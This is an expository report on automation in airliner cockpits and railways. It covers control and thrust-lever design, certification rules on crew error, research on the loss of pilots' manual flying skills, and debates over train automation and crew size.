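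Unlinked sticks have advantages too. They weigh less, leave a clear view of the displays, and avoid a mechanism that could jam both controls. If a pilot collapses onto one, the other pilot can lock it out with the button instead of fighting the weight. Linked columns also don't guarantee that a pilot will act on what they feel. In February 2019, the co-pilot of an Atlas Air Boeing 767 pushed the nose down after accidentally activating the mode for abandoning a landing. The captain's column moved as well, but he did not take over in time, and all three people on board died.

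Accident rates can't show whether linked or unlinked controls are safer, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in too many other ways. Newer technology can combine features of both designs. In the Gulfstream G500, a business jet, motors move each sidestick to match the other, which gives the crew the feel of linked columns in a small control. The motors add weight and more parts that can fail.

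### Moving and fixed thrust levers

On Boeing aircraft the thrust levers move when the autothrottle changes the power, so pilots can see or feel the change. On most Airbus airliners the levers stay in one position while the autothrust varies the power, so pilots have to read the change from the engine display.

A crash in São Paulo in July 2007 illustrates the danger of thrust levers that do not move with the autothrust. During the approach of a TAM Airlines A320, the autothrust reduced power while the levers stayed in the climb position. According to the flight recorder, one lever was still in that position after touchdown, and its engine pushed the aircraft forward while the crew tried to stop. The crash killed 199 people. An autothrottle that moved the levers would normally have brought both back to idle before landing.

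But pilots can overlook a moving lever if the movement fits what they expect. In February 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines 737 approaching Amsterdam indicated that the aircraft was about to touch down when it was nearly 2,000 feet up, so the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. The crew were trying to slow down, so the movement gave them no reason for concern. They did not notice the speed fall too low until the stall warning, and nine people died in the crash that followed.

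Airbus's arrangement has the advantage that a lever's position shows pilots the maximum thrust the autothrust may use, and it needs no motors to move the levers. Moving levers show more about what the engines are doing now, but pilots still need to watch the speed.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot override

Airbus's envelope protection normally sets limits that the pilot can't exceed. For example, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the highest angle of attack the computers allow. On the Boeing 777 and 787, a pilot can exceed the limits by pulling or turning the controls hard enough.

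A firm limit lets a pilot pull back fully at once, for example to avoid a mountain, without judging how close the wing is to stalling. It also protects against a frightened pilot who pulls too hard. Supporters of overrides argue that exceeding a limit may sometimes save the aircraft. They often cite the China Airlines 747, whose recovery from a dive put about five times the force of gravity on the airframe, twice the load it was designed for. Supporters of firm limits can reply that good protection might have prevented the dive.

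Firm limits are most dangerous when the computers receive false data, as on Qantas Flight 72. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same reading as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and wrongly lowered the nose. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The pilots stopped the descent by holding the stick back, but they regained normal control only after consulting engineers on the ground and switching off one of the units that supply air data.

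The crew could override the protection, but the method was indirect and hard to find in an emergency. A firm limit with a simple off switch would keep most of the protection and let the crew disable it when it acts on bad data. A confused pilot could still switch off protection that was working correctly.

### The rule on crew error

EASA adopted a general rule for cockpit equipment in 2007, and the FAA followed in 2013; both number it 25.1302. The American text, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires controls and information to be clear, precise enough for the task, and as accessible as the task's urgency demands. Pilots must be able to see the effects of their actions if safety depends on it. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene.

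The last requirement is that the design must, as far as practicable, help crews manage the errors that manufacturers can reasonably expect. EASA accepts four ways to do this. The design can let the crew detect the error or recover from it, ensure that the effects are obvious and leave the aircraft able to land safely, discourage the error with a guard or a confirmation step, or prevent the error from having any effect. Designers should not add too many guards to a control such as an engine shut-off, because the crew might then be unable to use it in time.

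The rule does not cover poor hand-flying, recklessness, sabotage or violence. It makes manufacturers partly responsible for the mistakes it does cover, which they might otherwise have blamed on pilots. EASA notes that regulators used to accept designs known to contribute to errors because they expected training to compensate. It now considers that approach often inappropriate.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace the altitude knob with a touchscreen. To show compliance, it first describes what the screen is for and what the pilots will do with it, in more specific terms than "enhance situation awareness". It then assesses how new and complex the screen is and how closely it is connected to other systems, and agrees with the regulator on which requirements need particular scrutiny and what evidence will satisfy them. For a simple feature, that evidence may be a comparison with a feature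 the regulator has already approved. A new type of control needs more evidence, so the manufacturer would have to show that pilots can use the screen in turbulence, that it confirms each entry, and that the crew know whose entry counts when both pilots touch it. Much of this requires tests with pilots in a simulator or an aircraft.

*Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, describes a method for predicting flight crew errors. It covers actions that pilots perform incorrectly or leave out, both in normal flight and in emergencies.

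FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) records that Boeing welcomed the rule, ALPA supported it, and nobody opposed it, although Cessna and Garmin worried about the cost of proving compliance. The rule may have met little resistance partly because it sets no maximum error rate. It relies on judgment about what is "clear" or "practicable", so two regulators could judge the same cockpit differently.

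EASA's guidance on system behaviour excludes systems that run with little or no crew involvement, including fly-by-wire controls, and refers designers to other rules for them. MCAS was this kind of background function, and pilots urgently needed to know what it was doing.

### IFALPA's demands

IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) covers any system that can move the control surfaces or change thrust, whether the autopilot is on or a pilot is flying by hand. The federation wants pilots to know the status of every such system at all times, choose how much automation to use, and be able to disengage a faulty system completely. It also says that taking over must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

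The original MCAS failed that test on both awareness and control. Pilots' unions have long made this demand. In *Automation of the Flight Path*, Oliver, Hoagland and Terhune (1982) gave ALPA's position that automation of critical functions is acceptable only if pilots can evaluate its results and take manual control. They criticised automatic landing systems for giving pilots too little information to do so.

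One of IFALPA's newer demands is that pilots be able to undo an automatic change of status immediately if it is wrong or if safety requires it. Air France 447 stayed in alternate law after its speed readings returned, so the crew could have regained stall protection if they had been able to restore normal law. But if they had restored it too early, the protection would have relied on false speeds. An undo control would therefore need to show whether the original fault was still present.

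IFALPA and EASA also differ on how much pilots should know about the automation. IFALPA wants them to understand the systems' architecture well enough to know the state of the automation at all times. EASA considers much of the internal logic unnecessary for pilots to know, as long as they can predict the behaviour that matters to them. EASA's approach is more realistic for an aircraft with thousands of internal rules, but it depends on the manufacturer judging correctly what matters. Boeing, for example, judged MCAS unimportant enough to leave out of the manual. IFALPA's approach would take more training, yet IFALPA asks in the same paper that training not be burdensome.

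The paper also states that manufacturers should install new systems of this kind only to solve proven safety problems. This would rule out a system meant mainly to save fuel or reduce crew size, however safe it was. It might also delay protection against a danger that had not yet caused an accident. IFALPA gives no evidence for this restriction, which goes well beyond keeping pilots informed and in control.

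### What happens when researchers change the display

Several experiments have tested whether better displays help. In 1998 Feary and colleagues at NASA had airline pilots fly a simulator with either standard mode labels or labels that described the aircraft's behaviour, such as climbing or descending to a target. Training in the automation's logic improved performance, and adding the new labels improved it further. This suggests that some mode errors come from labels written in engineers' terms.

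Alerts can also use senses other than sight. In 1999 Sklar and Sarter gave pilots small wrist devices that vibrated to signal mode changes the pilots had not commanded. The pilots detected more changes and responded faster than with visual signals alone, and they performed their other visual tasks just as well. A vibration can attract attention while the eyes are busy, though many kinds of vibration in one cockpit might become as confusing as many alarms.

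In a NASA experiment that Arthur and colleagues published in 2003, 16 pilots each flew 22 approaches and departures in cloud at a mountain airport in Colorado. On the last one, the researchers altered the guidance to lead into a mountain. All 12 pilots whose main display included a computer-generated picture of the landscape noticed and avoided the mountain. All four with the conventional main display hit it, even though they had a terrain warning system and a side view of their flight path. If the picture had made no difference, the chance of all four crashes falling in the conventional group was 1 in 1,820. However, the groups were small, and the result does not mean that the display would reduce mode errors, because what it shows is terrain.

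In the A350 trials that Niedermeier and Buch reported in 2025, returning captains praised the system pages. But every crew had the same displays, so the trials cannot show how much the pages helped.

More information can also make performance worse. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, crews had to decide which of two engines to shut down when the signs conflicted. Three-quarters of the crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's condition shut down the wrong one, compared with a quarter of those with paper checklists. The display gave an apparent answer that many crews did not check against the engine instruments. Few crews took part, but the difference fits other research on automation bias.

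In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder tested what happens when a cockpit aid gives pilots wrong information. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. One group had no aid, one had a display showing where the ice was, and one had a display showing what to do about it. Accurate information helped both groups with displays. When the information was wrong, both did worse than the pilots with no aid, and the group that had been told what to do did worst. Pilots who are told only where the ice is still have to choose an action, which gives them another chance to notice that something is wrong. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended showing pilots the condition rather than telling them what to do, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

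## What happens to flying skills when automation does the flying

When automation does most of the flying, pilots get little practice at the tasks they must do if it fails. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of this problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from aircraft.

Bainbridge argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate every task they can, and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. Her argument contains four claims that researchers can test:

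1. Manual skill fades without use. The size and timing of corrections suffer most, so an expert who has spent years watching may overcorrect like a beginner.
2. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often.
3. People who take over suddenly make poor decisions at first, because it takes time to build up a picture of the situation. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to do this.
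4. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get, so the most successful systems may need the most training.

Taking over from automation also demands more skill than ordinary work, since something has usually gone wrong already. Many operators in 1983 had learned to control their plants by hand, but Bainbridge worried that their successors might never acquire those skills.

She supported these claims mainly by reasoning. The studies of manual skill she cited compared experienced operators with beginners and did not follow experts to see whether they got worse.

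### Hands, eyes and thinking

Flying by hand requires hand control, which is moving the controls to hold a speed, height or course, and instrument scanning, which is checking each instrument often enough and combining the readings. Pilots also have to keep track of where they are, work out what to do next and diagnose faults.

These skills fade at different rates. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand control and scanning held up well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had declined significantly. Airline pilots keep flying, but with automation, so *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined whether they show the same pattern.

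Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines flew a NASA simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management system. Eleven flew at least sometimes with the autopilot off while following the flight director, but only two practised with both off.

With both switched off, the pilots usually stayed within the limits. During the arrival, they missed seven of 48 speed targets by more than 10 knots and five of 48 altitudes by more than 300 feet. With the autopilot on, they missed four speeds and one altitude. Climbing away from an abandoned landing was harder, and in one of the two hand-flown conditions they missed 12 of 32 speed targets. Casner and colleagues judged that the pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were rusty but largely intact.

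The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management system, using radio beacons and paper charts. All but one flew to the first beacon without difficulty, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb-away without a significant error. Four did not descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more.

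The researchers also made instruments fail, after switching off the alerts that normally warn of such failures. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their altitude. False airspeed readings, like those that began the emergency on Air France 447, caused more trouble. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one 13 times.

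Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time with the flight management system and 5 percent without it. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may keep their skills if they follow the automation's work closely. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. Easily distracted pilots might also make more mistakes without having lost any skill.

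The study tested these pilots only after their years with automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. The conditions were also harsh, since the second pilot, who worked for the researchers, carried out orders but pointed out no problems, and none of the 16 pilots ever practised with radio beacons. Airliners now rarely depend on beacons alone, so poor beacon navigation matters less than the trouble pilots had with false instrument readings.

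### Recent practice and long experience

Regulators had worried about hand-flying for some time. *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), a study from the UK's regulator, the CAA, concluded that crews of highly automated aircraft lose manual flying skills, but measurements were scarce. For *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight* (2006), Young, Fanjoy and Suckow had an instructor rate 110 experienced pilots in a training device with old-fashioned round dials. Those more likely to use automated modes scanned the instruments less effectively and flew less well by hand. Scanning skills therefore seemed easier to lose than in the NASA study, although some of these pilots may just have been unused to the dials.

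In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) took more detailed measurements of 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-cost airline. In a simulator, they flew an approach in cloud and a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director, then had to abandon the landing. All of them had just passed their annual check, but an examiner rated 22 percent of them as tolerable but notably weaker than the airline wanted.

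Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily (a correlation of −0.44 between practice and variation in speed). The pilots averaged only three such approaches, and this recent practice accounted for about 19 percent of the differences between them in how steadily they held airspeed. Total flying hours made no measurable difference. Years spent on less automated aircraft affected how pilots moved the controls, but not how accurately they flew.

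Ebbatson compared recent practice with about 70 measures of performance and found 12 significant relationships. Chance alone would produce about four, so some of the 12 are probably spurious. The speed result is among the least likely to be due to chance, and poor speed control is common in accidents involving hand-flying. But pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, so practice may not explain the whole correlation.

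Ebbatson's pilots flew short routes, and he expected a larger effect among long-haul pilots, who land much less often. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested this at a large European airline. The airline scheduled almost all the pilots at random instead of asking for volunteers, who might have been unusually skilled. The autopilot failed at the end of a simulated night flight, and the pilots had to follow the runway's radio beams by hand.

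Seven of the 27 long-haul captains flew outside the limits for a licence test, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. By a rough calculation, a gap this wide would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. But the captains' average deviations were also more than twice as large, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers' had included hand-flying.

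*Flying the Needles* (2016) describes a similar but larger test of 126 randomly selected pilots. It included captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, which separated the effect of rank from that of route. Fleet was the best predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice also predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. Rank and age are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between fleets, though the fleets may differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly. *Stirring the Pot*, an analysis of how pilots in the same four categories moved their sidesticks, also linked hand-flying skill to recent practice, especially in long-haul fleets.

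These findings are compatible with the NASA study, which counted only large errors. A pilot can become less precise without straying 300 feet from an altitude, and about three-quarters of the long-haul captains still met the licence standard. The results also matter for eMCO, because the pilot left alone at the controls would be a long-haul pilot, from the group with the least recent practice.

### Hours of hand-flying in a year

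The landing counts from the European airline give a rough estimate of how much each kind of pilot flies by hand, assuming that pilots work 11 months a year and make as many take-offs as landings. The table compares a pilot who flies by hand for five minutes per flight, three after take-off and two before landing, with one who does so for 15 minutes.

| | Long-haul captain | Short-haul first officer |
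|---|---|---|
| Landings in 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Landings in a year | 37 | 183 |
| Hand-flying at 5 minutes per flight | 3 hours | 15 hours |
| Hand-flying at 15 minutes per flight | 9 hours | 46 hours |

A long-haul captain would have to hand-fly for about 24 minutes per flight to match the short-haul pilot's 15 hours. Simulators can make up much of the difference. The pilots in the study had four simulator sessions a year, and an hour of hand-flying in each would more than double the long-haul captain's three hours.

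The legal minimum is lower still. US airline pilots need three take-offs and three landings every 90 days, and they can do these in a suitable simulator. At five minutes of hand-flying per flight, that is one hour a year.

### When more automation makes failures worse

Taking over from automation can go badly even if the operator has lost no skill, because someone who has only been watching may not understand the situation well enough to act. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. Most participants were students, so the results concern the effects of only watching more than the loss of professional skill.

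Few of the experiments reported conventional effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated and calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Tau is 1 if an outcome always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls. It measures how consistent the trend is, but not how large the change is.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
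|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation usually helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. The results for workload and situation awareness were only borderline.

The type of automation also mattered. Six experiments compared automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. Their average correlation was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people cope much worse with a failure if the automation has been choosing actions for them. They advised designers to keep people involved in decisions wherever they might have to take over.

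This fits the icing experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, one of the six, in which wrong advice did more harm when it told pilots what to do. But the published values show that the figure of −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both by Onnasch and the same two colleagues. The recommendation is sensible, but the number is too uncertain to use in designing a cockpit.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex work, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They later reported finding no such trade-off in experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that those experiments had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. The trade-off is therefore well supported for simple laboratory tasks, but its size in an airliner is unknown.

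### The fall in accident rates

Flying became much safer as automation spread, and anyone who worries about lost skills has to explain why. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per airline passenger boarding fell by 97 percent, from 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

Better engines, terrain warnings, weather information and training also contributed, so the fall does not measure the effect of automation. Automation very probably caused part of it, but automation can prevent many accidents and still weaken pilots' skills. If new equipment made emergencies that require hand-flying ten times rarer, but lack of practice made crews twice as likely to crash in one, such crashes would fall by 80 percent. Well-practised crews would have avoided half of the remaining crashes.

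The accident record is good evidence against the claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, but it does not show that pilots have enough practice. Hand-flying errors were common in the flight-path accidents that PARC/CAST selected. Pilots' voluntary reports show no significant difference in unstabilised hand-flown approaches between traditional and highly automated cockpits, but these reports are too patchy to rule one out.

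The past record might also overstate how safe flying will be in future, if today's safety still depends on pilots who learned to fly with less automation. All 16 pilots in the NASA study said they had practised hand-flying thoroughly in their first training, and Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold if airlines or flight schools cut that training. Ebbatson's results are more reassuring. If years on older aircraft give little protection without recent practice, a younger pilot who practises regularly may be just as capable.

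### Training and practice

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves in general, but only a realistic one can teach fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

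The FAA has gradually moved towards more hand-flying practice. In 2013 it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote hand-flying when conditions were suitable. In January 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, reported that the agency could not say how often airline pilots flew by hand and had no adequate process for assessing how well they did so or how well they monitored automation. The inspector general recommended guidance on measuring how well pilots monitor, and standards for determining whether airlines train them enough in hand-flying.

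The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123), published in 2022, advises airlines to train pilots in hand-flying and to have a policy on when they should practise it on ordinary flights. The circular is not binding, so each airline still decides whether to follow it.

Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to recover from stalls and from upsets, in which an aircraft unintentionally reaches an extreme attitude or speed. The training also includes slow flight, unreliable airspeed readings, and departures and arrivals flown by hand. The last two correspond closely to the weaknesses that researchers found when they tested pilots in simulators.

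Evidence on upset training suggests that pilots learn what they practise but do not extend it far. In 2002 Valerie Gawron tested 40 newly hired airline pilots in a jet modified to handle like an airliner. The pilots had different kinds of upset training and aerobatic experience. All 40 recovered from wind shear. Few knew how to use bank to recover when the nose was too high, and very few thought of using uneven engine thrust to stop a roll. They did not recover adequately from stalls caused by ice.

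Evidence-based training tries to prepare pilots for less predictable problems. Traditional checks repeat a fixed list of manoeuvres, so pilots know what is coming. Airlines using the newer method instead use data from accidents and normal flights to choose varied scenarios, and assess broader abilities such as decision-making and hand-flying. ICAO published guidance on evidence-based training in 2013.

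Experiments support the reasoning. Casner, Geven and Williams found in 2013 that airline pilots handled stalls and engine failures well when these occurred as they had in training, but much less consistently when they were unexpected. Landman's group found that varied practice prepared pilots better for a surprise. The new training's effect on accidents is harder to establish because airlines have too few accidents to compare.

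Long-haul pilots need additional measures to maintain their flying skills. *Flying the Needles* recommends dedicated hand-flying training, rosters that mix long-haul and short-haul flights, or more frequent moves between the two. Mixed rosters would provide the most practice, but the experiment did not test any of these measures. Moving pilots between aircraft types might also cause some mode confusion if they only half-remember how the types differ.

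According to Casner and colleagues, following the flight director by hand probably does too little to maintain instrument scanning skills, because the pilot only has to match the guidance. They suggest that pilots practise navigation and diagnosis more often, possibly on cheap computer simulators. They also propose that pilots monitor the automation more actively, but doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

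ALPA supports more hand-flying. Ewing reports in *Union Urges 'Back-to-Basics' Approach to Pilot Skills* that Wendy Morse, the union's first vice president and a Boeing 787 captain, wants pilots to "go back to our roots" and stay proficient throughout their careers. The research supports career-long practice, since neither early training nor long experience seems to be enough. But hand-flying in good weather does little to improve fault diagnosis, one of the weakest skills in the NASA study, so pilots would also need simulator time.

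### Practising with passengers on board

Hand-flying on ordinary flights has its own risks. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England. The weather was calm enough for the pilots to choose a manual approach, so they turned off the autopilot and autothrust. But they forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director did not show a command to descend. When they noticed they were slightly too high, they turned the flight director off too.

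The error was small and correctable, but the pilot flying could not stabilise the aircraft and let the speed fall too far. The aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway, which damaged it substantially. Investigators named the pilot's inadequate hand-flying as a significant factor. The case supports both sides, since the pilot clearly needed practice and the aircraft was damaged while he was practising. For this reason, some pilots told Ebbatson that hand-flying was a "catch 22".

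Practising manual flying on ordinary flights improves safety only if it prevents more crashes than it causes. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one flight in 10,000 loses its automation and that practice reduces the chance of a crash on such a flight from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Practice then prevents one crash per two million flights. If crews practise on one flight in ten, those two million flights include 200,000 practice flights, so practice improves safety only if it causes fewer than one extra crash per 200,000 practice flights.

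Nobody has measured these quantities for airline flying. Airlines can still keep the risk low by letting pilots practice manual flying only in good weather and light traffic, with a rested crew and a clear rule for when to turn the automation back on or abandon the approach. Pilots should practice handling engine failures and false airspeed readings in a simulator, where they can make mistakes, see the consequences and try again.

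## Trains, ships and road vehicles

An airliner in flight cannot stop and wait for help, and much of the pilots' argument for a second pilot rests on that. Trains, ships and cars can stop, though not always in a safe place. How far the argument applies to them depends on whether the vehicle can reach a safe state on its own, how long a person has to take over, and who or what acts as the backup.

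| Vehicle | Can it stop safely by itself? | Time for a person to take over | Main backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner in cruise | No, it has to reach a runway, sometimes hours away | Seconds to minutes | The other pilot |
| Metro train | Usually | Seconds, if the signalling has failed | Automatic braking, then the driver or control room |
| Freight train | Usually, but it may need a mile | Seconds to minutes | Automatic braking and the conductor |
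| Ship | Often in open water, seldom close to land or traffic | Minutes to hours | Other officers on board |
| Car with partial automation | Sometimes | Often less than 10 seconds | The driver |
| Driverless taxi | Usually, but it may block the road | Nobody on board can take over | The car's own software, with remote staff to advise it |

### Train automation and vigilance devices

Railways grade automation by the work it leaves to staff. At grade 1 a driver controls the train, and a protection system brakes if the driver goes too fast or passes a red signal. At grade 2 the train starts and stops by itself, while a driver in the cab usually operates the doors and watches the track. Grade 3 trains, such as those on London's Docklands Light Railway, have no driver in the cab but carry an attendant. Grade 4 trains, such as those of the Copenhagen Metro, can run with no staff on board.

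Unattended trains are well established. In 2018 UITP, an international association for public transport, counted more than 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro lines. Trains on these lines run on track closed to road traffic, often with doors along the platform edge, and a train with a fault can normally stop until staff reach it. The mining company Rio Tinto also runs driverless ore trains in Western Australia, which it supervises from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

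Stopping is not always safe, even for a train. In January 2015 a Washington Metro train stopped in a tunnel that was filling with smoke, and one passenger died. Operators therefore need a way to move a train out of danger as well as to stop it.

Where a driver works alone, railways use vigilance devices to detect whether the driver is asleep or ill. The simplest is a pedal or handle that the driver has to keep pressed. A more complex device, the alerter, monitors whether the driver is using the controls. If the driver does nothing for a certain time, it sounds and flashes an alarm, then applies the brakes if the driver still doesn't respond.

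American regulations set the interval in seconds between an alerter's prompts at roughly 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour. At 60 mph that is 40 seconds. At any speed, the train travels about two-thirds of a mile before the alarm starts. An alerter can therefore stop a train whose driver has collapsed on a long clear stretch, but it may act far too late if the train is approaching a sharp curve or a red signal.

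In January 2003 the driver of a passenger train had a heart attack near Waterfall, in Australia. The weight of his legs apparently held the safety pedal in position, so the brakes did not come on. A guard further back could have applied the emergency brake but did not. The train left the track on a curve at nearly twice the speed limit, and seven people died. The accident shows that neither a safety pedal nor a second crew member is a certain backup.

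Vigilance devices on trains can be useful even if they are crude, because a false alarm only causes an unnecessary stop. An aircraft has no equally safe response when a monitor wrongly indicates that the pilot is unconscious.

### The Washington Metro collision

Metros rely on signalling to detect trains ahead. In a track circuit, a transmitter sends an electrical signal through a section of rail to a receiver. A train's wheels and axles short-circuit the rails, so the signal no longer reaches the receiver and the system treats the section as occupied. A broken wire has the same effect, so most failures stop trains unnecessarily instead of letting them collide.

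On 22 June 2009 a circuit near Fort Totten station failed to detect a train standing in its section of track. Faulty equipment produced a stray signal that resembled the real one, so the system treated the section as empty. A following train, running automatically, kept receiving commands to proceed at speed. Its driver applied the emergency brake too late to prevent a collision, and she and eight passengers died.

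The driver was a backup, but she had no sign of a problem until the stopped train came into view, and then she had only seconds to act. In 2005, drivers near Rosslyn station had avoided collisions by braking by hand after a similar loss of train detection. That gave Metro four years to find the fault at Fort Totten. Engineers then developed a better test for the circuits, but the NTSB found that Metro had not put it into use across the system.

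After the crash, Metro had its drivers control the trains by hand. This reduced the dependence on the signalling but did not end it, because drivers still received their speed limits from the same track circuits. They were more likely to be watching the track, but they could also make mistakes, such as passing red signals or overrunning platforms.

Metro returned the Red Line to automatic operation in 2015, but this did not last. It restored automatic operation there in December 2024 and on its other lines in 2025, with a driver still in the cab. The NTSB had asked for the faulty type of equipment to be removed and for train detection to be checked continuously. These measures address the cause of the crash more directly than manual driving does, so the long interval should not be read as a judgment that people drive trains more safely.

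### One or two people on a freight train

American freight train crews shrank much as airline crews did. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling on crew size, puts the average crew at about five people in the 1960s and two in the 1990s. The remaining two are a locomotive engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

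If the engineer collapses, the conductor only needs to stop the train, not drive it to its destination, so a conductor is not a second driver in the way that a first officer is a second pilot. Much of the conductor's value comes after the train stops, when someone has to secure it with hand brakes, inspect a fault that may be two miles back, or separate the cars to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing.

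The dispute over one-person crews grew after the Lac-Mégantic disaster in Quebec in July 2013. An engineer working alone parked an oil train on a slope for the night and set too few hand brakes. The locomotive later caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, which caused the air brakes to leak off. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Canadian investigators could not determine whether a second crew member would have prevented the accident. It shows that parked trains must be properly secured, but it is weak evidence about how many people should drive them.

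In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* set a general minimum of two crew members, with exceptions for several kinds of operation. Smaller railways may keep one-person crews they had already used for two years, and may start new ones on trains without hazardous materials, if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety measures, including an alerter. The largest railways must apply for approval and show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. This is close to the European regulator's test for flying with one pilot at the controls.

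According to the Eleventh Circuit, the FRA had four main reasons:

- Freight trains were getting longer, in some cases to nearly three miles, and the rate of accidents from human factors rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022.
- Research that the FRA had sponsored described the engineer and conductor as solving problems together and catching each other's errors.
- Positive train control, a system that brakes a train to prevent certain collisions and derailments, was new and sometimes failed. It also left out eight safety functions that conductors perform.
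- Crew members and others described close calls. One former engineer said that his conductor had run out onto the front of the locomotive and saved a child who had not reacted to the horn.

The accident trend is the weakest of these reasons. Both sides in the case agreed that the largest railways run all their main-line trains with at least two people, so a good part of the increase presumably happened with two-person crews. The trend might justify caution about any further change, but it doesn't show that a second person prevents such accidents. The child's rescue is better evidence that a conductor can do something a protection system cannot, though one rescue doesn't show how often this happens.

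The railways mainly argued that no data show one-person crews to be less safe. The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, agreed that the FRA had not tied any accident to a crew having one person instead of two. When the FRA dropped an earlier version of the rule in 2019, it said it could not tell which crew size was safer. *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, published by NTU, a taxpayers' group whose foundation filed a brief for the railways, also says that one-person crews have operated safely.

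Neither side has much data to support its case. The FRA's accident form recorded how many crew members were on the train but not how many were in the controlling cab, a gap the NTSB had asked the agency to correct in 2016. Railways also point to Europe, where freight trains normally have a single driver. This is useful evidence that one person can drive a freight train safely, but European trains are much shorter, so walking back to a broken coupling takes minutes instead of most of an hour.

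Cost was also disputed. The FRA estimated that the 2024 rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork, and counted no extra wages because the large railways already use two people. Its estimate for the 2016 proposal was up to $27.7 million, which included the savings that railways would lose if they could not move to smaller crews. Branch considered the omission of these lost savings from the 2024 estimate a serious flaw. Her objection was reasonable, since the railways were unlikely to have challenged the rule in court over paperwork costs.

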